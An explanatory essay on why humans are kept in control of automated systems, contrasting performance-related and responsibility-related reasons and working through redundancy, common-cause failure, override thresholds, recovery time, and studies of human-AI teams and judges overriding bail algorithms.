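# Performance and responsibility as reasons for human control of automated systems

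## What are the two kinds of reason for keeping a human in control?

Human control of an automated system means a person can affect what the system does, by approving or correcting its outputs, or by stopping it. Pilots monitor autopilots, judges read computer-generated risk scores before sentencing, and drivers sit at the wheel of cars that steer themselves. Engineers could remove the person from many such systems, so anyone who wants to keep a person in control needs a reason.

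Suppose a hospital uses software to mark chest scans that show signs of cancer, and a radiologist reviews each result and may overrule it. She is the operator, the person who supervises a system, or approves or corrects its outputs, while it is in use. One reason to have her there is that she catches errors, such as a tumour the software missed. Another is that someone must answer for the diagnosis. If a patient asks why the hospital sent him home, a person has to explain the decision and, if it was careless, take the blame.

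Small changes to the case show that each reason can apply without the other. Suppose the software improves until the radiologist introduces as many errors as she corrects. The hospital can no longer claim that she makes its diagnoses more accurate, but the patient may still want a person to be responsible for his diagnosis. Now suppose instead that the hospital sends doubtful scans to a pool of outside readers and keeps no record of who read which. The readers catch errors, but no particular person is responsible for any diagnosis.

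*On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) divides the reasons for human control into performance-related and responsibility-related ones. A performance-related reason is that the system does its task better with a human in control. A responsibility-related reason is that a person should make the decision, or answer for it.

### In, on and off the loop

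Engineers and lawyers often describe the operator's position in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an output and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied the term to robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, which other writers call "off the loop", it acts without any human input or interaction.

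The same terms apply to the hospital. The radiologist is in the loop if she must sign each result before it reaches a patient. She is on the loop if the software files its own results while she watches and can withdraw any of them. Humans are off the loop if nobody can step in once the hospital has switched the software on.

These labels describe where a person stands but not how much she can do there. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if human supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. Usage also varies. The 2012 United States directive on autonomy in weapons includes both supervised and unsupervised weapons in its category of "autonomous weapon system", as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use "in the loop" for anyone involved in a single, particular decision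 made together with an algorithm. Their definition covers many people whom others would place on the loop, and it deliberately includes people whose involvement achieves nothing. A rule that only requires a human in the loop therefore does little to determine what role that person has or how much she can do.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" calls for more than nominal control, so that a person can affect what the system does and answer for it. McCoy and colleagues trace the phrase to a 2001 article on future warfare by T. K. Adams, who thought autonomous weapons were inevitable and saw them as a challenge to such control.

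Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, credit Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, with making meaningful human control a political demand. From 2013, Article 36 circulated papers asking states to make such control over individual attacks a requirement of international law. It argued that it is wrong to let machines apply force without human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells her to, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise meaningful control.

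Many states that would not accept a ban on autonomous weapons welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control". Abbink and colleagues attribute this partly to the phrase's openness. A state could keep some autonomous functions in its weapons as long as they remained controllable, and diplomats did not have to define "autonomy". People without technical training could also understand the idea. The drawback of this openness was that neither McCoy and colleagues in 2019 nor Abbink and colleagues in 2024 could point to an agreed account of what such control requires.

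Scholars nevertheless now apply the phrase beyond weapons, to self-driving vehicles, surgical and care robots, and software that advises people on decisions such as whom to hire. The usual term in public administration is "human oversight". Crootof and colleagues cite a count of over forty government policies that require people to oversee or be involved in decisions made with algorithms. Such rules often omit the reason for requiring a human, so it is useful to distinguish the kinds of reason.

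### The division of 2019

The paper by McCoy and colleagues is short and preliminary. Its seven authors, who include computer scientists, a cognitive scientist and people trained in medicine, met at a summer institute. They wanted to work out how to build meaningful human control, but found that they first had to explain why anyone should want it.

McCoy and colleagues distinguish between carrying out an action and selecting it. Performance concerns how well the system carries out the desired action. They include human adaptability under performance because it helps when a system receives inputs unlike those its designers prepared it for. Their example is the Australian government's automated debt calculation, which often overestimated the debts of people with irregular incomes because the design had not allowed for such incomes. They also include redundancy, which provides a second way to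 get the task right when the first fails, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

Responsibility concerns how the action is selected. McCoy and colleagues include the moral weight of human decisions in this category. They hold that sentencing, bail and parole call for human control because of their moral dimension, although some evidence suggests that algorithms predict reoffending at least as well as expert judges. Responsibility also covers liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. If a robot injures someone, it may be legally unclear whether the manufacturer, the programmer, the user or nobody must pay.

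Yet the background passage of the same paper lists three classes of reason: the human capacity for moral judgement, the need for legal accountability, and performance. The main argument treats the first two as one without defending that choice. Both can justify requiring a person even where the machine's results are good, but either can exist without the other. A law could make hospitals pay for every missed tumour whether or not a doctor had looked at the scan, so liability would be clear even if nobody had exercised any judgement. Conversely, a judge exercises moral judgement whenever she passes sentence, but in many countries the prisoner cannot sue her for it.

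The contrast between carrying out and selecting also works better for some systems than for others. It suits weapons, because a missile can strike exactly the building someone aimed it at, whether or not anyone should have aimed there. It suits the hospital less well, because the software's whole task is to select an answer, so a missed tumour is both a poor performance and a wrong selection. Parole is harder still, because it depends on how the task is defined. A statistician can score predictions of who will reoffend, but if the task is to decide who deserves release, a person's moral judgement is part of doing it well, and what looked like a responsibility-related reason becomes a performance-related one.

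The division still holds if we read it slightly differently than intended. A reason is performance-related if comparing results with and without the human could, in principle, confirm or refute it. It is responsibility-related if it depends on a person making the decision or answering for it, whatever the comparison shows.

Even then, the word "responsibility" can cover performance-related reasons too. Abbink and colleagues distinguish forward-looking responsibility (the duties of whoever is in control) from backward-looking responsibility (accountability after a wrongful harm). The radiologist's duty to examine each scan carefully is forward-looking, and its purpose is to prevent mistakes, which is also a performance-related aim. This overlap helps explain why people so often give both reasons together.

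McCoy and colleagues say that the drawbacks of human control fall into the same two kinds, but they do not label them. Most of the drawbacks they describe are losses of performance: awkward handovers from machine to human, biased decisions, and uncertainty among machines that depend on one another, such as driverless cars crossing a junction at speed. Their example of an automated escrow service, which holds money until both parties to a deal have met its terms, comes closer to a drawback involving responsibility. Such a service may be useful because no person with her own motives makes the decision.

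### Reasons that fit one side, both or neither

Longer lists of purposes fit this division less neatly. People who call for human control commonly have at least five purposes in mind: safety and precision; responsibility and accountability; morality and dignity; democratic engagement and consent; and the stability of institutions. Safety and precision are clearly matters of performance. Responsibility and accountability are reasons of the other kind, though a technical tool can sometimes provide part of the accountability needed by showing why the system gave one output and not another. Dignity is also closer to responsibility, because it concerns who or what makes a decision about a person.

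Consent and the appearance of control are neither performance reasons nor responsibility reasons. A defendant may need to understand his risk score well enough to accept or contest it, but the control then lies with him, not with an operator. Suppose a bus company keeps an attendant on its driverless buses because passengers trust the service more when they see a uniform, and the accident rate is the same with or without her. She doesn't improve the driving, and she isn't responsible for it.

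Crootof and colleagues give a more detailed list of nine roles that a lawmaker might want a human in the loop to play. They call the list illustrative and note that one person often plays several roles at once. Most of the roles fit the 2019 division, though Crootof and colleagues do not use it.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Place in the division |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct errors, fit outputs to the circumstances, counteract bias | Performance |
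| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Performance |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Responsibility |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person whom the decision affects | Responsibility, or both |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | Neither |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Performance, if slowness prevents harm |
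| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Neither |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | Performance, or neither |

The human's corrective role is sometimes simple. Crootof and colleagues cite a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud without any human involvement. An audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human had reviewed the case. Correcting bias is less straightforward, because an algorithm's conclusion may be statistically accurate on its data and still reflect an injustice in the world the data came from. A human who changes that conclusion might lower the measured accuracy but improve the decision, so the change counts as better performance only if the standard includes fairness.

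Organisations can describe two quite different arrangements as keeping someone accountable. A physician who receives a software recommendation can legitimately bear responsibility for the final decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Crootof and colleagues contrast her with a person who has no real ability to affect the outcome and merely bears the liability. When this protects the system and its makers at that person's expense, the person is a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

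The "warm body" role shows that the stated reason for keeping a human in control can differ from the real one. Professionals have an interest in keeping their jobs, and Crootof and colleagues observe that they often defend that interest by saying that a human must be there to correct errors. Radiologists today may have that interest and also be needed to correct errors. But better software would meet the aim of accuracy as well as a radiologist would, and it would not keep radiologists employed.

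McCoy and colleagues' division therefore does not cover every reason for having people around automated systems. Most of the reasons it leaves out are reasons for a person to be present, or for giving power to someone other than the operator. Few are reasons for the operator to have real control, so the omissions matter less than their number suggests.

### Control for its results and control for itself

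Philosophers call something instrumentally valuable if its value lies in its results, and non-instrumentally valuable if it would be worth having regardless of them. The 2019 division between performance and responsibility may look like the same distinction, with performance concerning the results of control and responsibility concerning control for its own sake.

The distinction between performance and responsibility only partly matches the one between instrumental and non-instrumental reasons. Every performance-related reason is instrumental, since the human is there to improve the outcome, but many responsibility-related reasons are instrumental too. Liability compensates injured patients and gives the hospital a motive to take care. Someone who values it for those effects cares about results, though not about the accuracy of one diagnosis.

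A human whose role is to protect dignity can have both kinds of value. Crootof and colleagues describe a weaker and a stronger form of the argument for this role. In the weaker form, the human protects dignity by what she does, such as taking account of a person's circumstances or giving him a chance to contest the decision. In the stronger form, her being human is enough, because the involvement of a fellow person shows respect. The weaker form is easier to defend, because the stronger one implies that a human shows respect even when she approves everything the machine puts before her and gives the person no hearing. Crootof and colleagues also cite an outright opponent of the stronger form, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who called such a view of automated decisions "neo-Luddite".

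How much dignity matters depends on who or what the decision affects. Crootof and colleagues remark that dignity gives no reason to have a human decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile. But they allow that keeping a judge in sentencing might be worthwhile for the sake of dignity and justification, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately, which they strongly doubt.

Control is also not always good in itself. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2023) notes that writers on artificial intelligence such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell treat having as much control as possible as good and losing it as bad. Elsewhere in life, control over other people is ethically problematic, while other forms of control are positive and perhaps good in themselves. Nyholm raises this issue for humanoid robots, where wanting complete control may be more ethically questionable than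 it is with a system that reads scans.

The distinction matters most when someone proposes a substitute for the human. A second program of a different design might catch the errors of software that reads scans, and a compensation fund might pay the patients that software harms. Anyone who wanted the radiologist only for those results would no longer need her. A person who believes that only a human should send another to prison will not accept any substitute, and may also object to a judge who signs whatever the software recommends.

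## How can a human improve the performance of an automated system?

A human can improve an automated system's results through redundancy, error detection and recovery, which McCoy and colleagues name as performance reasons in their background passage. Redundancy gives the system a second chance to get a case right. Error detection means finding and replacing wrong outputs without replacing too many correct ones. Recovery limits the damage after the system has failed. The radiologist might do all three in one morning, but each depends on different conditions, and someone who is good at one may be of little help with another.

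*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for the oversight of artificial intelligence, ranked from least to most demanding: handover, error detection and "synergy". In a handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Synergy at its fullest means that human and machine together do better than either would alone, so the human has to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones unchanged.

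### Redundancy

Suppose the hospital's software gives a wrong result on 1 percent of scans, and the radiologist misses 40 percent of those errors. Wrong results then remain on 0.4 percent of scans, or 400 in every 100,000 instead of 1,000. In general:

share of errors remaining = *p* × *m*

Here *p* is the machine's error rate and *m* is the share of the machine's errors that the human misses.

*m* is difficult to know. The hospital may have tested the radiologist on a set of difficult scans and found that she got 40 percent of them wrong. It can use that figure for *m* only if her mistakes are independent of the software's, meaning that she is no more likely to misread the scans the software got wrong than the scans in the test. Often she is more likely to, because a faint tumour is hard for anyone to see. If she misses 80 percent of the software's errors as a result, 0.8 percent of results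 remain wrong. With the same skill, she removes 200 errors instead of 600.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call this problem common-cause failure, in which several components that should back each other up fail because of one shared cause. It has long concerned the nuclear industry, whose safety systems rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) traces the idea to a 1975 study of reactor safety, which treated a cause broadly as a shared property, process, environment or outside event. A radiologist and her software could share a cause of any of these kinds. A worn scanner may blur the image for both, or the software may have learned from diagnoses made by doctors with the same training as hers.

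The NRC also says that people often try to show that two components will not fail together by testing the second after the first has failed, or by looking for differences between small parts. The NRC does not accept a successful test as evidence that the risk has gone, because a shared cause, such as a poor maintenance process, can affect both components even if their parts differ. A hospital would make the same mistake if it argued that its two readers must fail independently because one is a person and the other is a program.

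A simple way to include shared causes is the beta-factor model, which, according to O’Reilly's *Risk Assessment*, an international safety standard suggests for such calculations. The model treats a fixed fraction of failures, β, as common to all the components. Applied to the hospital, β is the fraction of the software's errors that are certain to mislead the radiologist too, and *m* is now the share that she misses of the rest:

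share of errors remaining = *p* × [β + (1 − β) × *m*]

If *m* is 40 percent, an overall miss rate of 80 percent corresponds to a β of two-thirds. Training her until she missed none of the other errors would still leave 0.67 percent of results wrong. Halving β would leave 0.6 percent wrong, even if her skill did not improve. The hospital might therefore gain more by giving her a different kind of image, or the patient's history, than by hiring a better reader of the same images.

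Independence is also hard to achieve on purpose. Software engineers once hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and putting the outputs to a vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. As the engineer Jack Ganssle recounts, 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version went through a million automated tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level for the problem they set. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption for systems that must almost never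 fail.

A person may differ from a program more than two programs differ from each other. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger et al., 2025) compared physicians with five large language models (programs that generate text) on more than 2,000 written case descriptions. When a model's five suggestions did not include the correct diagnosis, an individual physician still listed it in 30 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the model. The models also agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when the models were wrong. So adding a second model would have given less protection against errors than one would expect from its accuracy.

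Even so, physicians were more likely to miss a diagnosis when a model had also missed it. Individual physicians missed 49 percent of all diagnoses, but 62 to 70 percent of those that a model had missed. A hospital that used the 49 percent figure would therefore overestimate how often a physician catches a diagnosis that a model missed. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper bound for ordinary practice, because the platform that supplied the cases may have chosen them for their teaching value. The models also date from before 2025.

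A smaller comparison, with a newer model, was less favourable to the physicians. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 36 of 40 cases right. Most senior physicians and most mid-career physicians, working without the model, also got the other four wrong. Forty cases are too few to establish a rate, and some individual physicians may have been right. But a hospital that relied on the typical physician as a backup would not have corrected any of the model's four errors.

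The choice of a reviewer should depend on which errors she makes as well as how many. Suppose diagnostic software errs on 1 percent of scans. One radiologist, working alone, also errs on 1 percent, but she misses 80 percent of the software's errors because she finds the same scans difficult. Another errs on 5 percent, mostly scans the software reads correctly, and misses only 10 percent of its errors. If neither overrules the software when it is right, the first leaves 0.8 percent of the results wrong and the second leaves 0.1 percent, so the second is the better reviewer even though she makes more errors alone.

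### Error detection

That last condition often fails. An operator who can correct a wrong output can also replace a correct output with a wrong one, which is called a false override.

Suppose the software reads 100,000 scans and gets 1,000 of them wrong. The radiologist corrects 60 percent of those errors, which leaves 400, but she also wrongly overrides 1 percent of the 99,000 correct results, which adds 990. The hospital ends up with 1,390 errors instead of the 1,000 it would have had without her. She adds more errors than she corrects, even though she rarely overrides a correct result, because there are 99 times as many correct results as errors.

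Whether the radiologist helps also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, since a missed tumour may lead to a death and a false override may lead only to a further scan. She corrects 600 machine errors but adds 990 false overrides, so she helps only if a machine error is more than 990 ÷ 600, or 1.65, times as harmful as a false override. If a new version of the software makes only 100 errors and her own rates stay the same, she corrects 60 errors and overrides 999 correct results. A machine error must then be more than 16.65 times as harmful as a false override for her to help.

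To put this generally, let *h* be the share of machine errors that the operator corrects and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Let *M* be the cost of a machine error and *F* the cost of a false override. In an average case she saves *p* × *h* × *M* and loses (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*. She breaks even when these are equal, so she helps if:

*M* ÷ *F* > [(1 − *p*) × *f*] ÷ [*p* × *h*]

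If her work costs *k* per case, the difference between what she saves and what she loses must also be greater than *k*.

When both kinds of error are equally harmful, she must keep *f* below (*p* × *h*) ÷ (1 − *p*). She can therefore wrongly override about 0.6 percent of correct results when the software makes 1,000 errors, but only 0.06 percent when it makes 100. An operator who improved a mediocre system can thus make its successor worse, even if her own performance stays the same. The condition also assumes that she always gives the right answer when she overrides a wrong one. This is true if the only answers are "tumour" and "no tumour", but if there are many possible diagnoses, she may replace one wrong answer with another, and *h* should count only the errors she corrects.

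#### The threshold for acting

Hospitals can change *h* and *f* in two ways, and signal detection theory explains how they differ. The theory describes someone looking for a signal among noise, such as a radar operator telling aircraft from flocks of birds. Here the signal is a machine error, and the noise is the correct outputs, some of which look odd. The radiologist's override is a hit if the output was wrong and a false alarm if it was correct.

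A person's sensitivity is her ability to tell a system's errors from its correct outputs, and her threshold is the amount of evidence she requires before she acts. In the standard version of signal detection theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people aided by machines, the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for signals (here, errors) and another of the same width for noise (correct outputs). Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. When *d′* is zero, the curves coincide and she cannot distinguish errors from correct outputs.

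The radiologist who corrects 60 percent of errors and spoils 1 percent of correct results has a *d′* of about 2.6. Suppose that stays fixed while she changes how much evidence she asks for:

| Evidence required | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Machine errors left | False overrides | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 4.1% | 200 | about 4,070 | about 4,270 |
| Moderate | 60% | 1% | 400 | 990 | 1,390 |
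| Much | 40% | 0.23% | 600 | about 230 | about 830 |
| No radiologist | – | – | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

With the highest threshold, the same radiologist reduces the number of errors instead of increasing it, although she lets most of the software's mistakes through. A manager who counted only the mistakes she caught would prefer the lowest threshold, even though it leads to the most errors overall.

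The best threshold depends on how common the signal is and how good or bad each outcome is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out for automated weapons. The radiologist minimizes expected loss by overriding the machine when what she sees is more than [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [*F* ÷ *M*] times as likely to come from a machine error as from a correct result, where *p* is the machine's error rate, *F* is the loss from a false override and *M* is the loss from an uncorrected machine error. With 1,000 errors in 100,000 scans and equal losses, the threshold is 99. If an uncorrected error is ten times as bad as a false override, the threshold falls to 9.9, and she should override much more often.

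An instruction or a change in incentives may be enough to raise the radiologist's threshold. But raising it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and if both kinds were equally bad, even the best threshold would leave her with about 790 errors. To do better, she needs more sensitivity. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must reach the overseer in time, she must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. Showing the radiologist the patient's earlier scans might help with the first, and a clearer display with the second. A bonus for each software error she catches would probably help with neither, and would mainly lower her threshold.

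The design of the software can unintentionally change how much evidence a doctor requires before ordering a biopsy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measuring accuracy, or how often people agree with the machine, does not reveal whether a design has changed this threshold. Two displays could then give the same accuracy while one led to more missed tumours and the other to more needless biopsies.

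Using a machine's output well can also make a person a worse backup for it. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person who sees a machine's output before deciding should use two thresholds. For example, someone checking scans for tumours should be more willing to report one when the software has marked it, and less willing when it hasn't. This makes sense for a single scan, because the software's output is evidence, but it also makes her more likely to miss the tumours that the software missed. A hospital that wants an independent second reading therefore has a reason to let her read the scan before she sees the output.

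### Recovery

So far the operator has dealt with outputs that someone can still change before they do harm. Sometimes the system has already failed, as when an autopilot disconnects in a storm, and the question is whether a human can prevent the worst. The value of having her there is then:

value per operation = *q* × *r* × *L*

In this formula, *q* is the chance of a failure, *r* is the chance that the human recovers in time and *L* is the loss that recovery averts. Suppose a system fails in 1 of 10,000 operations and each failure costs 1,000,000 if nobody intervenes. A human with a 50 percent chance of recovery saves an average of 50 per operation, and one with a 5 percent chance saves 5. If keeping a human there costs 20 per operation, the savings exceed the cost only in the first case.

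*r* should include only failures that would otherwise have led to the loss. If an automatic brake would have stopped half of the runaway trains anyway, the driver gets no credit for those. Unnecessary interventions also count against her. If she wrongly takes over once in 1,000 sound operations and causes a loss of 10,000 each time, the average loss is about 10 per operation. This would reduce the value of the better operator from 50 to 40, and the worse one would do more harm than good.

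An operator can recover only if she has enough time between the first sign of trouble she could notice and the moment when the loss becomes unavoidable. That time depends on how fast the process moves and how much room there is for error, so a pilot at cruising altitude has longer than one about to land. It also depends on the warning. Gaube and colleagues observe that information arriving shortly before a failure leaves little chance to intervene, and that a sign may appear far from the part about to fail, so the operator must work out what it means.

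The operator needs time to notice the sign, understand what has gone wrong, choose what to do and do it, and the system then takes time to respond. Some delay remains even when she is paying close attention. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in Technology and Society by a former fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, gives a lag of about half a second between seeing a problem and acting on it. A car travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway covers 15 metres in that time. An operator who was doing something else needs longer, because she must first find out what state the system is in. She may also lack the authority to act, or have to ask a colleague.

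A small difference in warning time can greatly change how often an operator recovers from a failure. Suppose she needs between 5 and 15 seconds to recover, with every time in that range equally likely. She recovers from half of all failures if she has 10 seconds, but from only 5 percent if she has 5.5. Losing 4.5 seconds of warning therefore cuts her value from 50 per operation to 5. A better alarm could restore most of that value, as could a system that slowed down or held its position while she worked out what was wrong.

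For some systems, no alarm would help. According to Technology and Society, people often cannot respond to incoming rockets in time, which is why systems that defend against them have the authority to fire by themselves. Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, adds the example of groups of drones that share information and change course together. Even an alert operator may have trouble interpreting hundreds of them at once. Davidovic argues that whether such a system works better with a human in the loop is a matter of fact, and that if it works better without one, safety is a poor reason to keep one there. People can still decide beforehand what the system may do. For example, the commander of a ship with the Aegis defence system chooses in advance how much autonomy the system has against each kind of threat.

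### Unusual inputs and misleading averages

Human adaptability is more a reason why the other three mechanisms can work than a fourth mechanism, since an operator who understands an unfamiliar case is likely to succeed where the machine fails. Some unusual inputs occur without malice, like the irregular incomes that the Australian debt calculation handled wrongly. McCoy and colleagues also discuss malicious inputs called adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered to make a vision program misclassify them, although they look unremarkable to a person. Since these images don't fool the person, the person's errors and the program's are unlikely to have a common cause.

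*Technology and Society* shows that a vision program of the time often failed to recognise a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine pictured in odd positions, such as a bus on its side. Vision programs have improved since 2019, so the example is better evidence of the kind of failure that can occur than of how often it occurs now. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* reports a similar weakness in medicine, where the models' recurring errors included favouring common diseases even after recognising clues to a rare one.

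However, humans don't always do better with unusual cases. The physicians in the study of rare orthopaedic diseases were mostly wrong about the four that the model missed, and a doctor who has never seen a disease may favour common ones too. People have a clearer advantage when they know something the machine does not. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that people and machines complement each other best when the machine's digital data and the person's experience are both relevant to the decision. For example, a radiologist who can ask the patient about an old injury has information that the image lacks.

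Average accuracy can hide the value of a person who handles unusual cases better than the software does. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 scans are unusual. The software makes 500 errors on the ordinary scans and 60 on the unusual ones, while a radiologist working alone makes 1,000 and 10. The software is right 99.44 percent of the time and the radiologist 98.99 percent, so she looks worse on average.

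Now suppose an error on an ordinary scan does 1 unit of harm, because a later check usually finds it, while an error on an unusual scan does 100. The software's errors would do 500 + 6,000 = 6,500 units of harm and the radiologist's 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000. Giving the software the ordinary scans and her the unusual ones would reduce the total to 500 + 1,000 = 1,500. A trial might easily miss her advantage on unusual scans, since a sample of 1,000 scans would contain only one on average. To learn what she adds, the hospital would have to collect unusual scans deliberately and weight the errors by the harm they do.

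### Reviewing every case or only the doubtful ones

Dividing the work like this requires a way to tell which cases need a human. Many programs give a confidence score with each output, so an organisation can send the operator only the outputs with low scores.

Suppose the software in the earlier example marks 5,000 of the 100,000 scans as doubtful, and these include 700 of the 1,000 errors. The radiologist reviews only those scans, with the same rates as before. She corrects 420 errors and spoils 43 of the 4,300 correct results, which leaves 623 errors, compared with 1,390 when she reviewed every scan. She does better with a twentieth of the work because errors are more common among the scans she sees, which raises *p* in the break-even condition from 1 percent to 14 percent.

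The remaining 95,000 scans still contain 300 errors, which nobody will see. If she reviewed these scans too, she would correct 180 of the errors but wrongly override 947 correct results. That is worthwhile only if a machine error does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as a false override. Missing an early cancer may well do that much harm, and full review would then be right even though it would increase the total number of errors.

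All of this depends on how well the confidence score identifies likely errors. If it did not help at all, the 5,000 scans would in effect be a random sample, with about 50 errors. The radiologist would correct 30 and spoil about 50 correct results, so her break-even ratio would be 1.65, the same as for full review. A more awkward problem is that a program can give a wrong output a high confidence score. An adversarial image may get one, and the Australian system had no basis for marking its inflated debts as doubtful. Selecting cases by confidence would keep the operator from seeing the very errors she is best placed to catch. An organisation can limit this risk by also sending her a random sample of the high-confidence outputs, which would at least show how often they are wrong.

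Disagreement between a human and a machine can also trigger further human review. In what Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, a human and a machine each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. The process doesn't depend on the machine's confidence, so it can still catch errors the machine makes confidently. However, every case requires one human, and disagreements require a second.

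*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares having a second human settle disagreements between a human and a machine with the usual arrangement, in which a human decides after receiving the machine's advice. To illustrate the paper's formulas, suppose that in 1,000 cases each human is right 80 percent of the time and the machine 90 percent, all independently. The first human and the machine are then both right in 720 cases, only the human is right in 80, and only the machine is right in 180. The second human settles 64 of the 80 and 144 of the 180 correctly, which brings the total to 928 correct answers.

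Suppose instead that the human sees the machine's advice, and that when they disagree she accepts good advice half the time and bad advice a fifth of the time. She keeps 64 of her 80 correct answers but accepts only 90 of the machine's 180, which brings the total correct to 874, fewer than the 900 the machine would have got right alone. Advice works well only if she can tell good advice from bad, whereas the tie-breaker needs only to be good at reading scans.

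In this example, the second human has to decide 260 of the 1,000 cases. In the ten real datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, which include skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos, the share ranged from 22 to 49 percent. This takes more human work than having one person take advice, but less than having three people vote. A hospital could save its most experienced radiologists for the disputed scans.

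Errors with a common cause can undermine this arrangement too, because nobody reviews a case in which the first human and the machine make the same mistake. That happens in 20 of the 1,000 cases if their errors are independent. Suppose shared causes raise the number to 60, while the human and the machine each remain as accurate as before. The tie-breaker then has fewer disagreements to settle, and the number of correct decisions falls from 928 to 904, barely more than the machine achieves alone. If the tie-breaker tends to make the same mistakes as the first human, even that small gain may disappear.

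## Do humans in control improve performance in practice?

People who work with automated systems usually do better than they would alone, but often worse than the system would alone. Performance is a reason to keep a human in control only if the human and the system together do better than the system alone. A hospital has a reason to buy software if it helps a radiologist read scans better, but to justify keeping her on performance grounds, the hospital must show that she and the software together do better than the software alone.

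### The overall effect

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and most of the tasks were choices between fixed options.

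To compare such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. On this scale, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

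The figure of 0.23 is an average over two different situations. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71), but when the people were better alone, the combination did better than the people by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). For a hospital whose software already outperforms its radiologists, the relevant figure is the loss of 0.54, because the hospital is choosing between the software alone and the software with a radiologist.

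Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They had AI programs find and select studies and extract the figures, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

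Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. An employer therefore can't use the others, more than nine in ten, to decide whether to keep a human, however large the benefit they show. The two analyses share almost no experiments, which makes their agreement more impressive, though they share their authors and much of their method. The authors checked the AI programs' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

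In both analyses, the effects also varied much more between experiments than chance would explain. The average effect is a reason to doubt that adding a human helps, but it doesn't show whether a human would help in a particular hospital. In over 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the loss may come from that arrangement more than from human involvement in general.

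### Overrides by judges and radiologists

Participants in an experiment may take less care than professionals whose decisions affect real people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override the recommendation and often did.

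Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved after release. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges released some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and the behaviour of those defendants helped to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. This separates skill from leniency or, in signal detection terms, sensitivity from the threshold for acting.

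On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

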